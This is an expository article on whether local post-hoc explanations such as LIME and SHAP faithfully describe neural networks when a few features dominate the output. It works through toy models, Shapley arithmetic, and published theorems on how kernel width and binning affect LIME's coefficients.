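# Whether local explanations of neural networks can be trusted when a few features dominate the output

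## What a local explanation is and what a dominant feature does to it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. The function takes the features of an input and returns an output, which may be a class, a probability or a score. A feature here means one unit of the input that an explanation can name, such as a column of a table, a word of a text or a patch of an image. People call a trained network opaque because nobody can follow its computation by reading the weights, even though anyone with access to the network can print them.

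A local explanation describes why a model gave its output for one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about medicine and the patient, but the explanation applies only to that patient. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can differ because a feature that matters over a whole dataset may have no effect on a particular prediction.

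LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is a post-hoc method, meaning that it is applied after training and doesn't change the model. It runs the network on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate only has to imitate the network near that input. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?* that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. They contrast post-hoc methods with models that a person can understand directly, such as decision trees and linear regressions, which may predict less well than a neural network.

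The numbers in a local explanation are attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. A positive contribution raises the output and a negative one lowers it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A surrogate is an approximation, so it can be wrong about the network and still look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how correctly an explanation describes what the model does, from plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing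 about it prompts the judge to doubt it. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, raise the same worry about models that classify human-rights cases, where an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by judging whether it looks right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and need no explanation. People working better with explanations than without them doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better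 decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a third quality.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so somebody can always find an input on which it goes wrong. A user needs to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for this model, on inputs like this one. When a few features account for most of the output, the user also needs to know which features the explanation is faithful about.

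### Dominant features

The most direct way to measure how much a feature matters is to remove it. Sun describes a family of methods that delete, mask or replace one word at a time and record how much the output changes. A feature is dominant if changing or removing it affects the output far more than doing the same to most other features. Minor features also affect the output, but much less.

No natural threshold separates dominant features from the rest, so anyone who uses the distinction has to choose one. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) studied networks that predict the ratings of beer reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the human ratings moved in steps of 0.1, they called a word clearly relevant if removing it changed the output by at least 0.1. In the reviews they kept, usually only one or two words met this threshold. They caution that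 a word may still be essential in combination with others even if removing it alone changes the output little.

A feature can dominate one input or a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier also labeled posts without the word, and explanations of those outputs would have to include other features instead.

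Some evidence suggests that an explainer can identify the most important features more easily when one feature dominates. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, trained six kinds of classifier on five datasets and compared the features that each classifier's internals ranked highest. For one e-mail label, a single word had about ten times the average weight, and a logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier all ranked it first. For another label, the top word had less than six times the average weight, and the logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their twenty most important words. Agreement between classifiers rose with the concentration of feature weight in all five datasets, but the relation was statistically significant in only two. White tested no neural networks and measured concentration with a surrogate model for the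 whole dataset, so these results are only a hint about local explanations of neural networks.

### Two answers to "why this output?"

Even with perfect knowledge of the model, we would have to decide what the question means, and two interpretations are common.

An additive explanation divides the output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the output with no features known, and the other φ are the attributions. LIME's linear surrogate has this form. A selective explanation names a small set of features that suffices for the output, without assigning shares. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reserve the word "why" for selective explanations,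 in which the output follows from the values of the named features. They treat attribution as a measure of relative importance.

The best-known rule for dividing a model's output among its features comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Applied to a model, his method removes all the features, then puts them back one at a time in some order and credits each with the change in output when it enters. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

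Lundberg and Lee built the tool SHAP on this rule and proved that only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The attributions plus φ₀ must add up to the output. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that, in practice, SHAP estimates the values.

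The rule does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: replace it with a fixed reference value, draw a value from the data regardless of the other features, or draw one that fits the features still present. When features depend on one another, the last two choices give different Shapley values for the same model and input. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. The example below deletes the word, which is the simplest choice for a short text.

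### A model with three rules

Camburu and colleagues made up a model that scores film reviews from 0, the most negative, to 1. It returns 0.9 if "very good" occurs in the review. Otherwise it returns 0.7 if "nice" occurs, otherwise 0.6 if "good" occurs, and otherwise 0.

The first review reads "The movie was good, it was actually nice." The phrase "very good" does not occur, so the model applies the rule for "nice" and outputs 0.7 without reaching the rule for "good".

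Now for the Shapley values. The words other than "good" and "nice" change nothing whenever they enter, so they get zero, and only two orders matter:

- If "nice" enters first, the output goes from 0 to 0.7. Adding "good" then changes nothing. "Nice" gets 0.7 and "good" gets 0.
- If "good" enters first, the output goes from 0 to 0.6. Adding "nice" raises it to 0.7. "Good" gets 0.6 and "nice" gets 0.1.

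The average for "nice" is (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4, and the average for "good" is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3. They add up to 0.7, as they should. The model did not use "good" for this review, but "good" gets three quarters as much attribution as "nice", which the model did use.

The arithmetic is correct, and 0.3 is the right attribution for "good" when averaged over altered copies of the review. Without "nice", the model would have relied on "good" and returned 0.6. Shapley values average over the orders in which the words can be added, and "good" is added before "nice" in half of them, so it receives half of 0.6. In the review itself, "nice" was present and made "good" redundant, so "good" had no effect on the output.

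The second review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The rule for "very good" gives an output of 0.9. Three words matter this time, so there are six possible orders.

| Order of entry | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
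| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.417** | **0.367** | **0.117** |

"Nice" receives about three times as much attribution as "very", even though the model relied on "very good" and "nice" contributed nothing to the 0.9. A reader who takes the top two words as the reason for the output will wrongly conclude that the model relied on "good" and "nice".

Removing one word at a time gives another set of numbers. In the second review, removing "very" or "good" lowers the output by 0.2, while removing "nice" changes nothing, which fits the selective answer. In the first review, removing "nice" lowers the output by only 0.1 because "good" compensates for it, but removing both words lowers the output from 0.7 to 0. Single removal therefore understates the effect of a dominant feature that has a backup, and someone relying on it might conclude that nothing in the review dominates.

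### What suffices

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives a procedure for finding a selective answer. It sets a threshold that the output must reach for the decision to stand. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that keeps the output at or above this threshold when every other feature is masked, meaning replaced by its average value over the data. Trying all subsets would take too long, so the algorithm masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least, and then builds a subset from the features it masked last. It sets that subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they are no longer enough to reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate subsets, each sufficient for a positive verdict on the aroma.

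When the procedure deletes words instead of masking them, it gives {"nice"} for the first film review at a threshold of 0.7, and {"very", "good"} for the second at 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 for the first review makes "good" a second sufficient subset, and lowering it to 0.7 for the second review does the same for "nice". "Why exactly 0.9?" and "why a favourable score?" have different selective answers, so the person asking has to say which they mean.

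In a follow-up paper, *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) note that the two kinds of answer identify the same words when a review contains only one of the three phrases, as in "The movie was good." A dominant feature makes explanation difficult when other features would have determined the output in its absence.

### Which answer is right

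Camburu and colleagues argue in the follow-up that both answers are true explanations of the same output. Shapley's rule was meant to be fair to every player who could have contributed, and people sometimes want that. They cite a user study by Lundberg and Lee in which three people earn money according to the highest score any of them achieves. When the scores were 5, 4 and 0, every participant divided the money 3, 2 and 0, which is the Shapley division, even though the second person's score did not affect the amount earned. The paper does not report how many people took part or what instructions they had, so this is weak evidence, but the intuition is easy to share.

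Létoffé and colleagues consider it a flaw in SHAP that a feature can score 0 even when it alone determines the output. One of their examples has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. For the input where both features are 1, learning the first feature before the second raises the average from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25. SHAP averages these two changes, so the first feature scores 0. The second scores 0.25, although it cannot change the output while the first stays at 1. They propose computing Shapley values from a logical test of whether the known features are sufficient to determine the output, instead of from average outputs.

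On either view, a score of zero does not show that the model ignored the feature, and a large score does not show that the output depended on it. Someone who wants to know what determined this output can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from additive scores, even when the software has computed them correctly.

The selective answer can omit smaller contributions. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. When a review praises an "amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the smell and taste scores cancel, and the output is 1. The smallest sufficient set is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out "good", "smell", "bad" and "taste" even though the model used them. The Shapley values include these four words, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, even though the model treats all three aspects alike.

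Deletion can also create a contribution where there was none. Another of their models scores only the smell, and it attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". But if "Tastes" is deleted, the model attaches "horrible" to the smell. As a result, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". If "horrible" is changed to "amazing", the output stays at −0.3, but the value for "Tastes" drops to 0.02. Camburu and colleagues suggest looking at both kinds of explanation together. For the first film review, they would show that "nice" was enough and that "good" was redundant, though the model responds to it elsewhere.

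Camburu and colleagues (2019) argue that a weakness found on a toy model with three rules will probably persist on a more complicated model, and that trained networks rely on crude cues. They cite networks that judge whether one sentence contradicts another and rely heavily on the mere presence of a word like "sleeping". They also report that LIME and SHAP sometimes ranked a word as most important when it had no influence on a trained network.

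A model's complexity can also limit what a local explanation reveals about its other predictions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we know only that a model is a decision tree of some unknown depth, the SHAP values for one input don't rule out any pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. The same is true of anchors, which are selective explanations in the form of a rule. Both kinds of explanation are informative for shallow trees. A model with few dominant features is not necessarily simple in this sense, since its output can depend on a single feature in a very complicated way.

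Anyone judging a local explanation should therefore check whether it identifies the dominant features, and whether those are the features that determined this output or the ones that matter across altered copies of the input. The minor features need a separate check, because an explanation can get the top features right and the rest wrong, or leave the rest out. People also readily take a network's accuracy as a reason to believe the explanation, but whether accuracy bears on either check needs its own evidence. The newsgroup classifier, for example, was right 94% of the time even though it relied on the headers.

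## Fitting a LIME explanation and reading its coefficients

The attributions in a LIME explanation are the coefficients of its linear surrogate, so their meaning depends on how LIME alters copies of the input, weights them and fits the surrogate. For simple models, we can calculate the coefficients exactly and compare them with what the model does.

### From the input to altered copies

The first step is to choose the features, which need not be the numbers the network takes in. A text network usually works on embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words, but a person can only understand an explanation in terms of the words themselves. LIME therefore describes each altered copy of the input by a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each feature the copy keeps and a 0 for each one it loses.

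LIME treats the words of a text as features and makes each altered copy by deleting some of them at random. According to an older version of LIME's documentation, the software treats all occurrences of a word as one feature by default. Another setting treats each position as a separate feature and replaces deleted words with a placeholder. That setting is meant only for classifiers that use word order, according to the documentation, and most neural networks for text do.

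For an image, a segmentation program divides the pixels into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys some of them out. The explanation can therefore use only the presence or absence of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro, which patches cannot explain because the tone belongs to the whole image.

Tables are harder because deleting a number from a row leaves the row incomplete. By default, LIME divides the range of each column into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the training data. A feature is then a statement such as "column 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8". To make a copy, LIME picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. The copy gets a 1 for each column where its value falls in the same bin as the input's value.

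Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that LIME draws the columns independently, so columns that are correlated in the training data are not correlated in the perturbed copies. They also point out that LIME uses only the bins of the input, so two inputs with the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the network gives them different outputs. If a dominant feature's effect changes at a threshold inside a bin, two such inputs on opposite sides of the threshold therefore get the same coefficient for it.

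The network then computes its output for every copy. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, so each class needs its own explanation. By default, LIME uses 5,000 copies for tabular data and 1,000 for an image, according to its current documentation.

### Fitting the surrogate

Let f be the network, x the input, z an altered copy and z′ its row of ones and zeros. The surrogate is g(z′) = β₀ + β₁z′₁ + … + β_d z′_d, where d is the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the coefficients that minimize

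Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over all the copies. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's output is from the network's. The weight π(z) makes errors on nearby copies count for more:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / ν²).

Here D is a distance between the copy and the input, and ν is the kernel width. A copy identical to the input has weight 1, and a larger ν makes the weight fall more slowly with distance.

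The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. In the original paper it is zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

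The LIME software instead uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 perturbed copies of the input and a reasonably large kernel width, the result is practically the same as with no penalty. To shorten the list of features, the software adds them one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise it fits all of them and keeps those with the largest weights.

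The first film review from the previous section, "The movie was good, it was actually nice", is small enough to fit by hand. The model returns 0.7 if "nice" is present, 0.6 if only "good" is present, and 0 if neither is. The other words have no effect, so there are four cases to fit. With equal weights and no penalty, the least-squares coefficient of a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

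- For "nice", this is 0.7 − (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.
- For "good", it is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 − (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.3.

These coefficients happen to be the Shapley values. The constant β₀ is 0.15, so the surrogate's output for the full review is 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.85, while the model's is 0.7. A linear surrogate cannot express that "good" counts only when "nice" is missing.

If the kernel divides a copy's weight by four for each of the two words it loses, the coefficients become 0.22 for "nice" and 0.12 for "good". As the kernel gets narrower, they approach 0.1 and 0, the effects of removing one word at a time. The coefficients therefore describe each word's average effect across many shortened reviews when the kernel is wide, and its effect in this review with the other word present when the kernel is narrow.

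### The default kernel width

Anyone who reports a LIME explanation should report the kernel width. Published sources differ even on the default. For tables, LIME's documentation and a public copy of its source code, *lime tabular*, both give 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) give 0.75 times the number of columns. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, they give the square root of that product. For a table with ten columns, the three formulas give 2.37, 7.5 and 2.74, respectively.

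The formula for the weight also differs. The code takes the square root of the exponential, which gives exp(−D² / 2ν²) instead of exp(−D² / ν²). With the default bins, D² is the number of columns in which the copy and the input fall into different bins. A copy that differs from the input in every column therefore has a weight of about 0.41, however many columns there are. The original paper's formula would give it 0.17 at the same width. So the default neighbourhood of a table row is wide, and even the least similar copies affect the fit considerably.

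The default width is 25 for text and 0.25 for images. These widths can't be compared with the one for tables, because the software measures distance differently for text and images, using the angle between two rows of ones and zeros.

### A linear model explained by LIME

A method that is meant to explain neural networks should at least work on a model that people already understand. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME does with a linear model of tabular data. Their theorem assumes the following:

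- The model is f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, where a_j is the slope in feature j.
- The copies come from a normal distribution with mean μ_j in column j and the same standard deviation σ in every column. The columns are independent, and the bin edges are quantiles of this distribution.
- The weight is exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D is the ordinary distance between the values of the copy and those of the input. The software counts differing bins instead.
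- There is no penalty, and the surrogate keeps all the features.

With enough copies, the fitted coefficient of feature j is then very probably close to

β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j)).

Before weighting, the copies' values in column j are normally distributed around μ_j. Copies with values near x_j, the input's own value, get more weight, so the weighted values follow another normal distribution, with mean μ̃_j = (ν²μ_j + σ²x_j) / (ν² + σ²) and standard deviation σ̃ = νσ / √(ν² + σ²). (The paper's main text prints σ̃ without the square root, but the integrals in its appendix require it.) α_j is the share of the total weight that belongs to copies in the input's bin. If that bin runs from q₋ to q₊, then θ_j is σ̃² times the height of the weighted bell curve at q₊ minus its height at q₋, with the subtraction done first.

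The formula has a simpler reading. The factor −θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j)) equals the weighted mean of column j inside the input's bin minus its weighted mean outside the bin. So

β_j = a_j × (mean of column j inside the bin − mean outside the bin).

The surrogate's input records only whether a copy falls into the bin, so the surrogate can only compare the average output inside the bin with the average outside it. Because LIME draws the columns independently, the other columns have the same averages inside and outside the bin and cancel. The difference in average output is then a_j times the difference in the average of column j, so each coefficient is proportional to the feature's slope and is zero when the slope is zero.

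### Ten features, two of which matter

Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula on a model that uses only two of its ten features, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. They ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 copies and a kernel width of 1. The coefficients were about 11.4 for the first feature, about −4.1 for the second, and close to zero for the other eight.

LIME therefore found the two features that matter and got their signs right. But the first coefficient is almost three times the size of the second, although the slopes are equally steep. Equal slopes can validly get unequal attributions. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies the slope by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a value further from the average gets a larger attribution. LIME's multiplier also depends on the bin edges and the kernel width, which are settings of the explainer and unrelated to the model.

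Repeating the experiment with a kernel width of 0.53 made the second coefficient vanish but not the first, so the kernel was not simply too narrow for LIME to work. The model hadn't changed, and its output still depended on the second feature as strongly as on the first.

We can reproduce the effect with a made-up feature. Suppose that its values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that its slope is 10 and that the input's value is 0.5. The quartiles put this value in the bin from 0 to 0.674. The theorem gives the following coefficients:

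| Kernel width | Weighted mean of the column | Mean inside the bin | Mean outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 0.325 | −0.108 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.331 | 0.204 | 1.3 |
| 0.695 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.348 | 0.462 | −1.1 |

As the kernel narrows, the weighted mean moves from the average of the data towards the input's value, passing the middle of the bin at 0.337. At that point, the copies above and below the bin balance, so their mean equals the mean inside the bin and the difference is zero. If the kernel is narrower still, the coefficient has the wrong sign, and a reader would conclude that the feature lowers the output when it raises it.

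In general, the coefficient is zero when ν² = σ²(2x_j − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μ_j). A real kernel width can satisfy this only if the right-hand side is positive, which requires the input's value to lie in the half of its bin farther from the average. The coefficient cannot be zero in the highest or lowest bin, where there are copies on only one side of the bin. In the made-up case, a second feature with the same slope and a value of 1 would lie in the top bin and get a coefficient of 11.4 at a kernel width of 1, nine times the first feature's.

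### Why the surrogate misses the output

At the input, every feature is present, so the surrogate's output is the sum of its coefficients and the constant. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with many copies this sum approaches f(μ̃) − Σ a_jθ_j / α_j. This is the linear model's output at the weighted average of the bin, whereas the network's output is computed at the actual input. The two agree only if the input lies at that average or the errors of several features cancel.

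In the made-up case with a kernel width of 1, the average inside the bin is 0.331 and the input's value is 0.5. This feature alone puts the surrogate off by 10 × (0.331 − 0.5) = −1.7. More copies won't remove the error, because they only bring the surrogate closer to the same wrong value. Garreau and von Luxburg ran their two-feature example 100 times, and the errors clustered around the non-zero value that the theorem predicts. They suggest treating the error as a hint about how reliable the explanation is. That seems sensible, but an error at the input does not mean that the surrogate has picked the wrong features, since in this example it picked the right ones.

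### What the theorem guarantees when few features matter

If a linear model uses only a few of its features, LIME will give the unused ones coefficients near zero, so in this setting it does not show dependencies that the model lacks. The theorem does not guarantee that the coefficients of the used features reflect their relative importance, or even that every used feature appears in the explanation. A dominant feature can vanish just as a minor one can, because the multiplier doesn't depend on the slope.

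Whether a coefficient counts as near zero also depends on how much it varies between runs. The coefficients vary because LIME draws the copies at random. The theorem's bound on this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound also grows with the steepness of the whole model, because the surrogate treats all values in a bin alike, and the changes a dominant feature causes within its bins become noise in the fit. If a minor feature has a slope of 0.1 and a dominant one has a slope of 10, this noise may hide the minor feature's effect, even though its expected coefficient is correct. Running LIME several times shows how much the coefficients vary.

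### The same question for the actual software

The theorem describes a simplified LIME. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default software, including its binning and distance measure. For a linear model, the coefficient is the slope times the difference between the mean of the input's bin and the average of the means of the other bins. This formula does not depend on the kernel width, so with the default weights, changing the width cannot make a feature's coefficient zero in a linear model. The case at 0.53 is therefore a property of the simplified version.

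The choice of bins can still change a feature's coefficient when its slope stays the same. Suppose the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the slope is 1. Four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. If the input's value lies in the top bin, the coefficient is that bin's mean minus the average of the other three, or 7.5 − (−2.5) = 10. If it lies in the third bin, the coefficient is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.3, so two features with equal slopes can have coefficients that differ by a factor of three. Five bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and a value in the middle bin gets a coefficient of 0 − 0 = 0, whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this case with ten features and an input near the centre of the data. Going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

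An analyst can also turn off the binning. A linear surrogate fitted to the column values themselves can match a linear model exactly, which removes the cancellation. However, the explanation then consists of slopes instead of ranges, and many people find ranges easier to read.

### From linear models to neural networks

Most of the second analysis does not require a linear model. It assumes that all columns are numerical, the input lies within the range of the bins, the fit has no penalty, there are many copies, and the model's output is bounded over that range, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, under these assumptions, a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero. They checked this on a non-linear model of wine quality that ignored six of its columns, and the coefficients for those columns were zero apart from sampling noise.

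A trained network rarely ignores a feature completely, but the result extends to features that hardly affect the output. For any bounded model, the coefficient approaches the weighted average output of the copies inside the input's bin minus that of the copies outside it. The other columns have the same distribution in both groups, so if changing one feature never moves the output by more than 0.01, its coefficient cannot exceed 0.01, apart from sampling noise. A coefficient clearly larger than the noise therefore means that the network responds to that feature for at least some of the copies.

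A feature can get a high LIME coefficient even if the network does not respond to it near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump. For an input far from the bump, LIME still gave the first feature a high coefficient, because the input and the bump fell into the same bin for that feature. They expect this to matter less in tables with many columns, where such overlaps are rarer.

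A feature with a coefficient of zero can still be important. For example, a network might output 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. In a text with both words the output is 0, and removing either word changes it to 1, so both are dominant. If all samples are weighted equally, the average output is 0.5 with the first word and 0.5 without it, so its coefficient is zero. The same is true of the second word. A narrower kernel would give both words negative coefficients. The coefficients of non-linear models can therefore depend on kernel width, a dependence that the default software avoids for linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg saw one feature's coefficient change sign as they varied the width for another model of the wine data.

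For a non-linear model, LIME's coefficients only approximately reflect the model's slopes at the input. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg explained a smooth non-linear model of house prices with 13 features, using a kernel width of 1. The coefficients roughly matched those that their theorem for linear models predicts from the slopes at the input. They argue that the proof should extend to functions that curve only a little near the input, if the kernel is not too wide. A neural network may not meet this curvature condition, especially where one feature flips the output.

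Text and images avoid the problem with bins because their features are either present or absent. If the network's output is a sum of separate contributions from words or patches, a surrogate without a penalty reproduces it exactly, whatever the kernel width. The film review shows what happens when the contributions are not separate. Mardaoui and Garreau extended the mathematical analysis to text and images in two 2021 papers.

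### What an explanation can rule out

A person who reads an explanation usually wants to infer something about other inputs, such as what would happen if the dominant feature were a little smaller. Günther and colleagues ask when such an inference is safe. In their setup, a person who hasn't yet seen the explanation knows only the model's output for one input and the class of functions the model belongs to, and many functions fit this knowledge. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how these functions can behave on a random sample of other inputs.

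The paper whose decision tree results were mentioned in the previous section also studies gradients of differentiable functions. A gradient lists the function's slopes at the input. Suppose that the data come from a closed and bounded region in which every part has some probability. If all we know is that the function is differentiable, its gradient is uninformative. The proof takes any function that fits the known output and bends it in a tiny region around the input until it has the required slopes. Its outputs on the rest of the sample don't change, so the slopes can't rule out any of those outputs. Limiting only how steep the function can be does not help. Gradients become informative if we also limit how fast the slopes can change, because the slopes at the input then constrain the function nearby.

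None of these theorems is about LIME. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of a gradient explanation, and many of their negative results also apply to anything computed from the gradient at the input. LIME's coefficients can't be computed from that gradient, because they are averages over copies that may lie far from the input. A similar argument probably works for LIME, since a flexible enough function can change its outputs at any finite set of points while keeping the averages almost the same, but Günther and colleagues do not prove this.

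This is consistent with the guarantee about unused features. A large coefficient rules out every function that ignores the feature, but it does not rule out functions that depend on the feature only at inputs outside a given sample. Those functions can produce any outputs on that sample.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not solve the problem either. Separate knowledge of the model's complexity helps, such as a limit on how fast its slopes can change. Günther and colleagues also cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) for the related finding that attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties in general settings.

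Under the strict standard used in these proofs, an explanation is uninformative if it leaves every pattern of outputs possible, even if some are far less likely than others. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and a clue that is usually right can help someone debug a model. Günther and colleagues accept this, and they leave for future research explanations that make some behaviour unlikely without ruling it out. Their objection concerns high-stakes decisions, where a person may treat a coefficient as proof of how the network would behave if the input were different.

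## Choosing how far from the input to sample

A surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood describes the network's general behaviour, because altered copies that share little with the input count almost as much as close ones. One fitted over a narrow neighbourhood describes the network's behaviour near the input. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, hardly any altered copies carry weight, and LIME may return coefficients near zero for every feature. A dominant feature can therefore look strong, weak or absent, depending on the width.

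### One review at several widths

In the previous section, the coefficients of "good" and "nice" for the first film review shrank as the kernel narrowed. The surrogate has one coefficient per word, but each word has two effects. Adding "good" raises the output by 0 if "nice" is present and by 0.6 if it is absent. Adding "nice" raises it by 0.1 if "good" is present and by 0.7 if it is absent. Weighted least squares mixes the two effects in the same proportion for both words:

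- coefficient of "good" = 0 + 0.6s
- coefficient of "nice" = 0.1 + 0.6s

Here s is the share given to a word's effect when the other word is absent. If the full review has weight 1, each one-word review has weight a, and the empty review has weight b, then s = (1 + 1/a) / (1 + 2/a + 1/b).

| Weight with both words | Weight with either word alone | Weight with neither | "good" | "nice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
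| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

As the weights concentrate on the full review, the coefficients tend to 0 and 0.10 only if the empty review's weight falls fastest. LIME's kernel meets this condition because the empty review is further from the input than the one-word reviews. The last row shows what happens when the condition isn't met.

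The word "nice" determined this output, but the narrow fit gives it only 0.10 of the 0.7 because "good" would determine the output if someone removed "nice". The wide fit gives "nice" more, but it also gives 0.30 to the unused "good". No choice of weights gives 0.7 to "nice" and 0 to "good". "Nice" leads "good" by 0.1 in every row, so in this example the choice of width changes the sizes but not the ranking.

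### Features that matter everywhere and features that matter here

Sampling from a wide neighbourhood can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a high income raises a loan network's output by 0.5 for every applicant, and a guarantor raises it by 0.9, but only for applicants under 21. If a tenth of the equally weighted copies are under 21, the surrogate estimates an effect of 0.5 for income and 0.09 for the guarantor. For a 20-year-old applicant, the guarantor is the dominant feature, but the explanation ranks it far below income.

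In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that LIME tends to make this mistake because it draws copies from the whole range of the data and only afterwards gives the close ones more weight. They compare the two kinds of feature to splits in a decision tree, where a split near the root affects most predictions and one near a leaf affects only a few.

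Their demonstration uses the half-moons dataset, in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents on a plane. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and ran LIME with default settings on three inputs. For each surrogate, they drew the line where its output crosses 0.5. The forest's boundary bends around the crescents, so the three lines should have had different slopes. Instead, the lines had similar slopes and followed the boundary's overall direction rather than its direction near each input. Reducing the kernel width to 0.5 turned the line for another input part of the way towards the local boundary.

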